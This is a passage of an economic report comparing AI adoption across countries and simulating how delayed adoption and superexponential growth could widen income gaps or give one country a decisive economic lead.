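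In the middle group, Poland has about four times South Africa's income. Anthropic's figure predicts that Poland uses Claude 2.7 times as much per person, while Strauss's predicts 1.9 times. The link with income is therefore weaker in this group, but still present. It nearly disappeared when the analysis included Seychelles, whose very high score probably comes from people elsewhere routing their internet traffic through the islands. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) finds that income explains about 17% of the variation among middle-income countries when Seychelles is excluded.

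The link between income and AI use should weaken somewhat within a single income group, because the countries have more similar incomes and income can therefore explain less of the difference between them. Strauss also concludes that middle-income countries use more AI than their wealth predicts, but a flatter line shows only how use changes with income within the group, not whether the group as a whole uses a lot. The World Bank's comparison suggests that it does not. Strauss has a stronger case that education, language and internet access may matter more than income for these countries, and that Anthropic's data don't show whether living standards will diverge.

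Anthropic found that people in poorer countries use Claude more for coursework, while those in richer countries use it more for work and personal matters. According to the World Bank, computing occupations account for 48% of use in middle-income countries, while use in high-income countries is spread across many professions. A country can therefore have many AI users even if they are all students and programmers.

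Use is becoming more even within the United States. Anthropic (2026) estimated that if recent trends continued, use per person would be equal across the country within two to five years. It found no such trend between countries from August to November 2025, though three months is a short time to look for one.

### Why the records miss much of China

Anthropic's index excludes China because the company does not offer Claude there. Microsoft includes China but warns that its data for China, Russia and Iran are limited. The 19 services in Microsoft's 2025 method include DeepSeek and Alibaba's chatbot but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular in China.

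Microsoft estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI in the first half of 2025. By the end of that period its estimate rose to 20%, or about 195 million people, after a surge in the use of DeepSeek. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state agency that surveys households, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the whole population, and 602 million by December. The agency and Microsoft define users differently, and a survey may count people who have barely tried AI, but their mid-2025 figures still differ by more than 300 million people.

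The figure used for China could even change the comparison between North and South, because China has a little under a quarter of the South's working-age people. If 36.5% of them used AI in mid-2025, instead of 15.4%, the South's average would have been 18% and its gap with the North about five points instead of ten.

Each source has other gaps. Anthropic's country figures come mainly from its consumer app. They exclude use by firms that build Claude into their own software, where 74% of use is for work, compared with 46% on the app. A country where people prefer ChatGPT will score low on Anthropic's index even if it uses a lot of AI. OpenAI's figures, in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), show people using ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, but cover only individual accounts, not company accounts.

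A 2024 International Monetary Fund study by Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues looked at jobs instead of company data. It estimated that AI could take over or assist with many of the tasks in 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. These estimates measure where AI could be useful, not where people use it. They also rely on descriptions of American jobs, so a clerk in a poor country who works on paper is counted as just as exposed as a clerk in Chicago with a computer. The share of exposed jobs is one and a half times as high in advanced economies as in emerging ones, but the difference in Claude use is fourfold, which suggests that the mix of jobs explains only part of it.

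### What firms report

People who use a chatbot at home may do nothing different at work, so the table compares official surveys of firms by Eurostat, Britain's Office for National Statistics, the US Census Bureau and Statistics Canada.

| Place | Date | What counted as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2025 | At least one AI technology | 20% |
| Britain | September 2025 | Any form of AI | 23% |
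| United States | December 2025 | Use in any part of the business | about 18% |
| Canada | Second quarter of 2025 | Use in producing goods or delivering services | 12% |

These figures do not show that Britain is ahead of Canada, because the surveys asked different questions. Wording made a large difference in the American survey. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, the figure rose to more than 17%. Many firms evidently used AI for things like advertising or paperwork but did not consider it part of production.

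The surveys also cover different firms. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which use AI least. In the EU, 55% of large firms used AI in 2025 but only 17% of small ones, so the share of people who work for a firm that uses AI is much higher than 20%.

Use is growing fast by any of these measures. The EU's share was 13.5% in 2024, and Canada's doubled in a year. Such jumps would have taken decades if AI spread through firms as slowly as nineteenth-century factory technologies did.

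A country can rank high in AI use by firms but low in AI use by individuals, or the reverse. In 2024, Denmark led the EU with 28% of firms using AI, while France was below the EU average with 10%. Microsoft estimates that 41% of French people used AI in mid-2025, compared with 27% of Danes. Either French workers use AI without their employers reporting it, or they use it mostly outside work. Microsoft blends European data with the world average, which may also distort the comparison.

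None of these surveys measures how heavily a firm uses AI. A firm that writes one advertisement with ChatGPT counts the same as one that has handed its customer service to AI agents. Among EU firms that used AI in 2024, about a third used it for marketing and sales, the most common purpose.

In early 2026, Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia that came closer to measuring how deeply firms use AI. About 70% of the firms used it, far more than in the official surveys, probably because larger firms had more influence on the result. But the executives used it for only an hour and a half a week on average. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years, though firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over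 the next three.

### More code and more robots

AI has changed production most visibly in software. According to Microsoft, programmers uploaded changes to the code-sharing site GitHub 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year earlier. In Japan the increase was 129%. AI agents contributed to 2.3 million accepted code changes in March 2026, up from 83,000 in May 2025.

More code does not necessarily mean more useful software. An AI agent may upload its work in many small steps, and much of the new code may come from hobby projects that nobody else will use. Even with AI writing code, American firms employed 8.5% more software developers in 2025 than in 2024. Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, suggests that firms order more software when it becomes cheaper, but adds that it is too early to be sure.

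China installs far more new factory robots than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 54% |
| Japan | 44,500 | 8% |
| United States | 34,200 | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,600 | 6% |
| Germany | 27,000 | 5% |

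China installed almost nine times as many robots as the United States. Chinese manufacturers supplied 57% of the robots installed in China in 2024, the first year they outsold foreign manufacturers there. China has thus learned to build robots as well as use them, much as Japan did with textile looms.

China is adding robots faster than any other country, but it still has fewer per manufacturing worker than the United States or South Korea. In 2024 it had about two million robots in use and roughly 100 million people in manufacturing, or about 200 robots for every 10,000 workers. The United States had about 300, and South Korea more than 1,000. The federation's widely quoted figure of 470 for China in 2023 implies a manufacturing workforce of only 37 million, which seems to leave out most of the people who work in smaller factories.

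Robots are also an uncertain sign of AI use. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements, such as welding the same joint on every car, and do not need modern AI. They show that a country has the engineers, suppliers and capital to automate its factories. It is reasonable to guess that these also help it adopt robots that can see, plan and switch between tasks, but the installation figures cannot confirm this.

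### China's AI Plus programme

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called AI Plus to spread AI through the economy. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and for China to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

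The plan does not define the penetration rate. If a new phone with an AI assistant counts as an intelligent device, China could approach 70% simply as people replace their phones. If the target means that 70% of firms must run AI agents in their daily operations, meeting it would require far more extensive use of AI than any of the surveys above found.

A more detailed plan for manufacturing followed in January 2026. Its targets for 2027 are 1,000 high-quality industrial AI agents, 100 sets of industrial data and 500 example applications for other firms to copy. None of these targets measures output, so a local government under pressure to meet them might approve agents that few factories use.

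China's industry ministry said in early 2026 that more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI. The EU's rate is 20% for all firms and 55% for large ones, and the ministry's threshold for a "larger" manufacturer falls somewhere between the thresholds for those two groups. The figure therefore does not show that Chinese factories are ahead of European ones. It does seem at odds with Jeffrey Ding's view that China is poor at spreading new technology, although his evidence came mostly from cloud computing and older industrial software.

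The programme could still matter a great deal if Ding is right that wide use of AI determines which countries lead economically, because no other large country has set such targets for its whole economy. A fair test would compare productivity at Chinese factories that adopted AI early with productivity at similar factories that did not.

### How much has reached national output?

No country's national accounts yet show a clear rise in output from using AI. American output per hour grew by between 2% and 3% a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Some economists think this faster growth shows the first effects of AI. But it began in 2023, when few firms used AI extensively, and productivity growth has picked up for a year or two in the past without any new technology to explain it. Britain and France, where Microsoft estimates that a larger share of people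 use AI than in the United States, had much weaker productivity growth in 2024.

Spending on data centres also makes it harder to tell how far AI has entered production, because it adds to a country's output during construction whether or not anyone later does useful work with the AI.

Studies of individual workplaces have found larger effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved the most. But customer support suits AI unusually well because the same questions come up often.

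In a November 2024 survey of American workers, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that those who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours a week. Across all workers, including those who did not use it, the saving was 1.4% of hours.

A simple calculation shows why such savings are hard to see in national statistics. Suppose that all workers produce the same amount, that a share *u* of them use AI, and that each user saves a fraction *s* of their time and spends it producing more of the same. Each user's output then rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s*), and total output by a factor of

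1 + *us* / (1 − *s*).

The table counts everyone who uses AI in the United States (33%) and the United Arab Emirates (73%) as using it at work.

| Workers using AI | Time each user saves | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| 73% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| 33% | 25% | 11% |
| 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 73% | 50% | 73% |

At current levels of use per user, the Emirates' lead of 40 percentage points would be worth about 2% of output, or roughly one year of normal growth. A country where a third of workers save half their time gains far more than one where almost three quarters save two hours a week. Rankings by number of users are therefore a poor guide to which economies AI is transforming, just as the date the telephone arrived in a country was a poor guide to its economic effect there.

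One explanation for the missing growth is that people use AI for little of their work, which fits well with the executives' use of an hour and a half a week. On this view, nothing else needs explaining, and output will rise as people give AI more of their work.

The productivity J-curve is another possible explanation, since firms may still be paying for reorganisation that has not yet raised output. National statistics would then understate the progress of the country reorganising fastest, because that country would bear the highest costs first.

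Saved time may also not turn into more output. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect strongly, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the workers' survey answers about AI to official records of their pay and hours. Users saved about 3% of their time, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect of more than 2%. AI also created new work for some people, including teachers who had to check whether pupils had used it for homework. The survey data are from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks unaided, so the results may not apply to agents.

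Some of AI's benefits may not show up in economic statistics. A free chatbot that explains a medical letter or helps a child with algebra adds almost nothing to measured output, however much people value it. Such benefits could matter more in poor countries, where coursework makes up a larger share of AI use and people have fewer alternatives. They don't help these countries catch up much, because they don't provide the money for chips, power stations or factories.

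If the J-curve explanation is right, firms that spent the most on reorganising around AI in 2025 should become more productive than similar firms within a few years. If the time AI saves is instead spent on checking and extra tasks, they will not, even if their staff use AI all day.

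## Simulations of what late adoption would cost a country

No country's output statistics yet show clear gains from AI, so estimates of what a late start would cost come from simulations. Their results vary widely. In one, a ten-year delay leaves poor countries with a fifth of the income they could have had. In others, the countries that gain most from AI pull less than 10% further ahead of those that gain least by the end of the decade.

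The first result comes from *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, which the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published on 3 August 2026. Rafael Latham-Proença, who wrote it, makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

### An economy made of tasks

The model treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck, welding a joint or filing taxes. Machines do a share *f* of the tasks and people do the rest. If the economy spreads its capital K evenly over the machines' tasks and its labour L evenly over the people's, output is

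Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1−f))^(1−f).

In this formula, doubling the number of machines multiplies output by 2^f, so output rises by 32% if machines do 40% of the tasks and by 87% if they do 90%. Each extra machine adds less than the one before because the tasks that still need people limit output. If machines do every task, doubling them doubles output, part of which pays for more machines, and growth need not slow down.

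The growth rate under full automation is the share of output that the economy invests, multiplied by the output each unit of capital produces in a year, minus depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. Latham-Proença takes a rate of 18% from a 2024 simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and calls it a published benchmark and not an estimate. In that simulation, the economy invests 56% of its output, each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, and depreciation is 10%, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18. With an investment share of 25%, which is closer to today's, and 5% depreciation, each unit of capital would have to produce 0.92 units of output a year to reach the same growth rate.

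Automation follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again when only the hardest tasks remain. If *u* is the share of people's original tasks that machines have taken over after *t* years, and the whole transition takes *T* years, then

u = [σ(6t/T − 3) − σ(−3)] / [σ(3) − σ(−3)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

In the central case, Latham-Proença sets *T* at 15 years, allowing a few years for software and research and about another decade for factories, power supplies, regulation and the reorganisation of firms.

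The model does not calculate growth during the transition from the production function. It draws a smooth path between 2% growth at the start and 18% at the end:

growth + 0.05 = 0.07^(1−u) × 0.23^u.

The 0.05 is depreciation. When machines do half the tasks, growth is 7.7%. This shortcut makes the model easy to follow, but it means the growth rates for partial automation are assumptions.

### Why poor countries may automate late

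AI is better at office work than at physical work. Banking, law and software make up a large part of the American economy, while Mali depends more on farming and mining. The first wave of automation can therefore take over much more work in the United States.

Machines for physical work, such as self-driving trucks and drones that spray crops, are expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest rates on loans to buy them. An AI boom could make borrowing even harder by drawing capital to rich countries, where it would earn more.

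Low wages also make automation less attractive. Suppose a robot can do one person's job for $50,000 a year, including power and repairs. An employer in Seattle who pays a worker $65,000 a year for that job would save $15,000 by using the robot. An employer in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, who pays $2,000 would lose $48,000.

Finally, a robot needs reliable electricity, spare parts, data and managers who can reorganise the work around it. China has car factories full of robots, so it can add a better robot to an existing line, while Zambia would have to build the factory as well.

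The model leaves out the mix of tasks and treats the other three reasons as a higher cost of machines relative to workers, though they differ in kind. A government can shorten the delay with cheaper credit or better power supplies, but low wages mostly disappear as a country gets richer.

### From a cost disadvantage to a delay

In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs no more than a person. Machine costs fall steadily everywhere and halve every *h* years. If machines cost *R* times as much relative to labour in the follower country as in the leading one, they must halve in cost log₂R more times before the follower's firms buy them. The delay is therefore

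D = h × log₂R.

With a halving time of three years and a tenfold disadvantage, D is 3 × 3.32, or about ten years. In the robot example, the wage in Seattle is 32.5 times the wage in Lilongwe, which would give a delay of 15 years. But a worker in Lilongwe probably gets less done in a year, so labour costs per unit of work differ by less than wages do.

Nobody has measured the three years or the tenfold disadvantage. Latham-Proença bases the ten-year delay mainly on Comin and Mestieri's adoption lags. Slow countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. The model adds a few years because poor countries also use new technology less intensively. The cost formula shows that ten years is plausible but does not independently confirm it.

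The formula implies that copying would speed up along with growth, which is disputed. The delay is proportional to the time machine costs take to halve, so if those costs fell twice as fast, the delay would shrink from ten years to five. The leader's own transition would also take half as long. Latham-Proença therefore considers the combination of a very fast transition and a very long delay hard to justify.

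The formula also holds each country's labour costs constant. If incomes in poor countries rose several-fold during the transition, wages would probably rise too, and automation would become profitable sooner than the model predicts.

### What ten years of delay would cost

The central case compares two futures for all developing countries except China, a group of 5.4 billion people with an average income of $4,200. In one, AI raises their growth at the same time as in the leading countries. In the other, the same rise comes ten years later. The table gives values calculated from the model's equations.

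| Year | Tasks taken over in leading countries | Growth in leading countries | Income without delay ÷ income with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 24% | 4.4% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 100% | 18% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 100% | 18% | 4.4 |
| 25 | 100% | 18% | 5.0 |

The late adopters end up with about a fifth of the income they would have had without the ten-year delay. Ordinary growth continues during the delay, so the model counts only the 16 percentage points that AI adds to annual growth. Compounded continuously over ten years, that added growth multiplies income by e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95. A rough check using the full 18% growth rate, compounded annually, gives a similar multiple of 1.18^10, or 5.2.

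After five years the delay has cost only 4% of income, and most of this gap opens after year ten. A government that waited for its own statistics to show a problem would by then be years behind.

The late adopters still become much richer. By the model's equations, their average income after 25 years is about $22,000, compared with $108,000 without the delay and less than $8,000 without AI. Compared with no delay, the income they lose over the 25 years, discounted by 4% a year, totals $1.25 quadrillion, or more than 11 years of the world's present output. Coefficient Giving puts the value of shortening the delay by one year at $42.6 trillion.

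Those totals depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time and gives the gap once it has stopped widening.

| Assumption changed | Final gap |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | 5.0 |
| Delay of 5 years | 2.2 |
| Delay of 20 years | 25 |
| Machines take over 75% of tasks | 2.7 |
| Machines take over 50% of tasks | 1.8 |
| 10% growth under full automation | 2.2 |
| 30% growth under full automation | 16 |

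The length of the transition affects when the gap opens, but not its final size.

The model stops after 25 years. If growth then stays at 18% everywhere, the gap between leaders and followers remains fivefold. If growth is superexponential, the gap keeps widening. If AI's boost to growth is temporary, the gap closes, because followers still get the end of the boost after leaders have slowed down. The gap could also close while growth stays high, if followers began to grow faster than leaders. Latham-Proença thinks we should not count on this, because the gains would have to come from ideas, which anyone can copy, rather than from machines, which somebody has to pay for and ship.

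### If robots disappoint or followers stall

The central case assumes that robots can do almost all physical work, from cooking to construction, nearly as well as people. Latham-Proença concedes that the argument becomes much less important if they can't. In that case, poor countries, which have many young workers, could specialise in making physical goods for export while AI took over office work elsewhere. Today's industrial robots are far less capable than the model assumes.

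Another assumption is that every follower completes the same curve as the leader, only later. Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected to this assumption after reading a draft. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Many countries have still not fully adopted electricity or computers, so Andersen thinks the obstacles modeled as a fixed delay have often stopped adoption partway. The few countries that caught up started with low-wage exports, as South Korea did, and AI may remove that option by automating the work.

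Latham-Proença replied that the assumption is probably too optimistic. The model could give poor countries a lower limit on automation or a lower final growth rate, but that change would complicate the model and only strengthen the case for helping these countries catch up.

If followers never automated more than 75% of the tasks that machines take over in the leading countries, the model's equations imply that they would eventually grow at about 12% a year while the leaders grew at 18%. The gap between them would then widen by a factor of 1.8 every decade, and shortening the delay would matter less than removing whatever kept the followers from automating the remaining tasks.

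AI might also speed up its own spread. For example, a chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough chemical engineers could get advice from an AI model. Latham-Proença sees this as a reason for hope, but doubts that it could overcome all four causes of delay. Under the cost formula, if AI halved the followers' disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold, the delay would fall by three years and the final gap from 5.0 to about 3.1, which is a large improvement but leaves most of the delay in place.

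Past adoption lags may be a poor guide to the delay, because they come from technologies with ordinary returns. Firms would have far more reason to adopt quickly if automation could make an economy grow at 18% a year. That would help where firms lack an incentive, but less where they lack electricity, skills or foreign currency, or where richer buyers outbid them for a limited supply of machines.

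The model also leaves out trade. Growth in rich countries would raise demand for poor countries' exports, but Latham-Proença expects this to benefit mainly minerals, energy and tourism. Ethiopia's clothing factories, by contrast, would have to compete with automated ones in China.

### Simulations with trade but without full automation

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, model a much more limited kind of AI. Their study, by economists at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and at Harvard, leaves out robots and looks ten years ahead. It estimates the productivity gain in each industry as

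gain = time saved per task × share of tasks AI can speed up × rise in the share of firms using AI.

The study sets the first factor at 30%, based on experiments with tasks such as programming and customer service. The second ranges from just over 30% to 60% across countries in the central scenario. For the third, Filippucci and colleagues count only firms that use AI heavily in their main business, about 4% on average in OECD countries. They assume this share will grow as it did for computers and the internet, which 40% of American firms were using ten years after the technologies' breakthrough.

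If AI can speed up half of a country's tasks and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. The study multiplies this by 1.5 to allow for extra investment, which gives 9% over the decade, close to the top of its results. In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, with the United States near the top of that range and Mexico and Colombia near the bottom.

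Some of the figures behind these results are uncertain. The study's statistical method estimated heavy AI use among Indian firms at 0.04%, while several surveys suggested it was 50% higher than in the United States. Filippucci and colleagues mostly use the higher figure, which makes India one of the biggest gainers outside the OECD.

Trade affects these gains in two opposite ways. When AI makes banks or software companies more productive, their customers abroad pay less. These lower prices account for up to half of the total gain in central and eastern Europe, and more than half in some Latin American countries. But a country's exporters also face cheaper competition. Filippucci and colleagues simulated each country in turn going without AI while all the others adopted it. The typical OECD country gained only 0.03 points a year, because lost sales cancelled out nearly all the benefit of cheaper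 imports.

In a separate simulation, an industry adopts AI faster if it buys many of its inputs from countries that use AI more, because it also learns from its suppliers. With this learning as strong as it appears to be for patents, the effect was small. With learning about six times as strong, Mexico's gain tripled and those of Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica rose by 40% to 90%, but the ranking of countries hardly changed. Filippucci and colleagues chose the stronger figure to bring Latin American adoption up to the level of the slowest European countries, so these larger gains show a possible effect of learning rather than an estimate of its actual effect.

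### What the IMF and OECD expect for poorer countries

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a simulation for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), includes low-income countries, which *AI Meets Trade* does not report on separately. A country's productivity gain in the simulation depends on how many of its jobs AI could affect, how well prepared its institutions and workforce are, and whether it has access to chips, data centres and foreign partners.

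In simulations, AI raises world output by 1.3% to 4% over ten years, depending on how much it raises productivity. American output rises by 1.9% to 5.6%, and low-income countries gain about half as much as advanced economies. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, the United States gains more than three times as much as they do. Better preparation narrows the difference but does not remove it.

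In this simulation, AI affects trade partly through exchange rates. It makes services such as health care and education cheaper in rich countries, which lowers the value of their currencies against those of poorer countries. That makes rich countries' exports more competitive. Countries get help from abroad through access to technology and partnerships, not by learning from their suppliers as in *AI Meets Trade*.

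Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, doubt that a preparedness score adequately describes the poorest countries. Such a score counts a lack of electricity or literacy as a disadvantage, but someone with no electricity cannot use AI at all. ChatGPT use per person in low-income countries is about a tenth of that in rich ones, a much wider gap than the twofold difference in the IMF's growth estimates.

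This OECD study mostly reviews evidence and has no simulation of its own. It cites gains of 0.05 to 0.3 points a year for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure AI needs, assuming that heavy use by firms will rise much within ten years only in the leading countries. It also considers possible advantages, including young workforces, knowledge from abroad and, in some countries, strong exports of services. Many poor countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, but Chaar and colleagues found no similar leap in factory automation. They conclude that the obstacles probably outweigh the advantages.

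*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for the short run. It uses data on 16 industries in 56 economies and finds that advanced economies are likely to gain more, because they have more knowledge-intensive industries and are better prepared.

### Why the results differ so much

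The disagreement is partly about how far ahead to look. The table compares the gaps that AI adds between leading and lagging countries after ten years.

| Simulation | Assumption | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Latham-Proença | Central case | 1.4 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 0.95 against 0.1 points a year | 1.09 |
| Cerutti and colleagues | American gain of 5.6% against half as much | 1.03 |

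At this point, the gap in Latham-Proença's model is far from fivefold. The other simulations end here, but in this model the leading economies are growing at 12% a year, and that rate is still rising.

The estimates disagree mainly about how much AI adds to growth, not about how long the delay lasts. Filippucci and colleagues also give every country the same S-shaped curve and shift it in time. They expect 2% to 10% of Mexican firms to use AI heavily in 2034, roughly the share in leading countries such as Ireland now (about 7%). That is a delay of around ten years, as in Latham-Proença's central case. A ten-year delay costs about 10% of income if AI adds 0.95 points a year to growth, but 80% if it adds 16 points.

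The dispute is therefore over how much AI can add to growth. In *AI Meets Trade*, AI helps people do some of their tasks faster, and extra investment raises the gain by half. In Latham-Proença's model, machines replace people in every task and then produce more machines. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* suggests that this assumption matters more than many of the obstacles economists raise. When Epoch AI added three of these obstacles to its own simulation, growth still became explosive near full automation. The three were developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and workers who cannot move to other tasks.

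Short of full automation, growth and the cost of delay depend heavily on how much the remaining human tasks limit output. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes economists' low forecasts to such "weak links". In a paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, weak links limit the rise in output to about 4% by 2040, and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. On Latham-Proença's smooth path, annual growth is 7.7% when half the tasks are automated. If weak links matter as much as Jones and Tonetti think, growth at that stage would be far lower, and so would the cost of delay.

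### A second Great Divergence?

In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would cause a second Great Divergence, but it did not forecast the gap. It also excluded AI that can do every human task, the case in which the simulations predict the largest divergence. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the annual economic report published in April, repeated the question and again concentrated on what economists can measure today.

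Latham-Proença treats the gap as a loss to billions of people that better policy could reduce, while the Council treats it mainly as a race that the United States should win. The Council notes that private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 was more than $470 billion in the United States and about $50 billion in the European Union, and it praises the administration for working towards American dominance. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) described the main purpose of the Council's paper as documenting the divide between rich and developing countries, but the paper's discussion of how countries were growing before AI concentrates on the United States, Europe and China.

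The Council cites a 2022 forecast by Alonso and colleagues that AI would raise American output by 4.7% to 19.5% in the long run. The high figure applies if AI mostly replaces unskilled workers, which is also the case in which poor countries fall behind.

Some of the Council's evidence is weaker than it appears. AI-related investment added an annualised 1.3% to American output in the first half of 2025, and the Council argues that this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts, such as Acemoglu's 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years. But those forecasts cover what people will produce with AI, while the 1.3% is spending on data centres and equipment, as the Council acknowledges in a footnote. The Council also notes that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, have grown more than twice as fast as the G7 since ChatGPT came out. The partnership dates only from 2025, so it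 cannot explain growth that began in 2022.

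## Could the leading country outgrow all the others?

In Latham-Proença's central case, growth levels off at 18% a year, so the gap between early and late adopters eventually stops widening. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers the case where growth keeps accelerating instead. The leading country might then end up producing more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

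Davidson thinks this could lead to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Even a twofold lead in output could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, according to Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that several countries in the past 300 years could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years.

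Even an enormous lead in output would not give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival that could still use its weapons. In an online discussion of Davidson's essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is already 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either. Davidson agreed that the essay had overlooked this. Another participant replied that a country so far ahead might eventually be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could use them.

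### Growth that feeds on itself

A country can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could also increase its labour supply by building chips and robots that do the work of people. This added labour would produce more output, which the country could use to build more chips and robots.

If technology stood still, this loop would make growth fast but steady, as in Latham-Proença's model. Growth becomes superexponential if some of the extra labour goes into research, because better designs make each doubling of output quicker than the last.

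Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so it doubles whenever output doubles. The table applies the equation to a leader that starts with twice the follower's output and grows at 2% a year at first.

| Years | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Output gap |
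|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 45 | 20 | 20% | 1.8 | 1.8% | 11 |

The follower's output takes the same path as the leader's, always 50 years behind. The output gap widens only because the leader's growth over the preceding 50 years keeps increasing. After 50 years the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before some physical limit slows growth.

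Davidson's argument holds even if growth stays far from infinite. If the leader's economy is 50% larger and both countries grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If the lag stays at 14 years while growth speeds up until output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with an economy 128 times the follower's and more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks that AI and robots could eventually double in weeks.

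Growth has not accelerated like this in modern times. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the sceptical side notes that American growth has stayed around 2% a year for more than a century, despite electricity, modern chemistry and computers. The other side answers that AI could substitute for human labour in general, which none of those technologies did.

### Why the leader would need half of world output

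The table treats each country as isolated. Davidson argues that the size of the whole trading bloc determines how fast its members grow, because countries that trade can specialise and share ideas. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries all traded with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

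Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share of world output grew from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. American output is now a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio grew eightfold, the United States would produce 73% of world output. China's output is a quarter of the rest of the world's, and the same growth would bring it to two thirds of the world total. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left more than 90% of output elsewhere.

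An alliance could start with more than half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%. But so small a majority would give the alliance little advantage until late in the acceleration. In Davidson's equation, a bloc that started with 50.5% of world output and 2% annual growth would take 49 years to become twice as large as the rest of the world. By then its output would have risen about 50-fold and would be growing at about 100% a year. If the acceleration stopped earlier, the bloc would never get that far ahead.

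### Doing without foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Without machines from the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would struggle to make advanced chips and would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows.

Davidson accepts that ending trade suddenly would be expensive, but thinks the leading country might do it anyway. If output fell to a third of its former level everywhere, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. Recovery would take 48 years if output doubled every 30 years, 19 months if it doubled every year, and about seven weeks if it doubled every month. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate better terms.

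This reply assumes that both sides lose equally. If a leader with 60% of world output had its output fall to a third of its previous level, while the rest of the world's fell only to two thirds, the leader's share would drop to 43% and it would no longer be on course to outgrow the others. A leader that relied on foreign chipmaking equipment could easily lose more than the rest of the world.

### Factories outside the leading country

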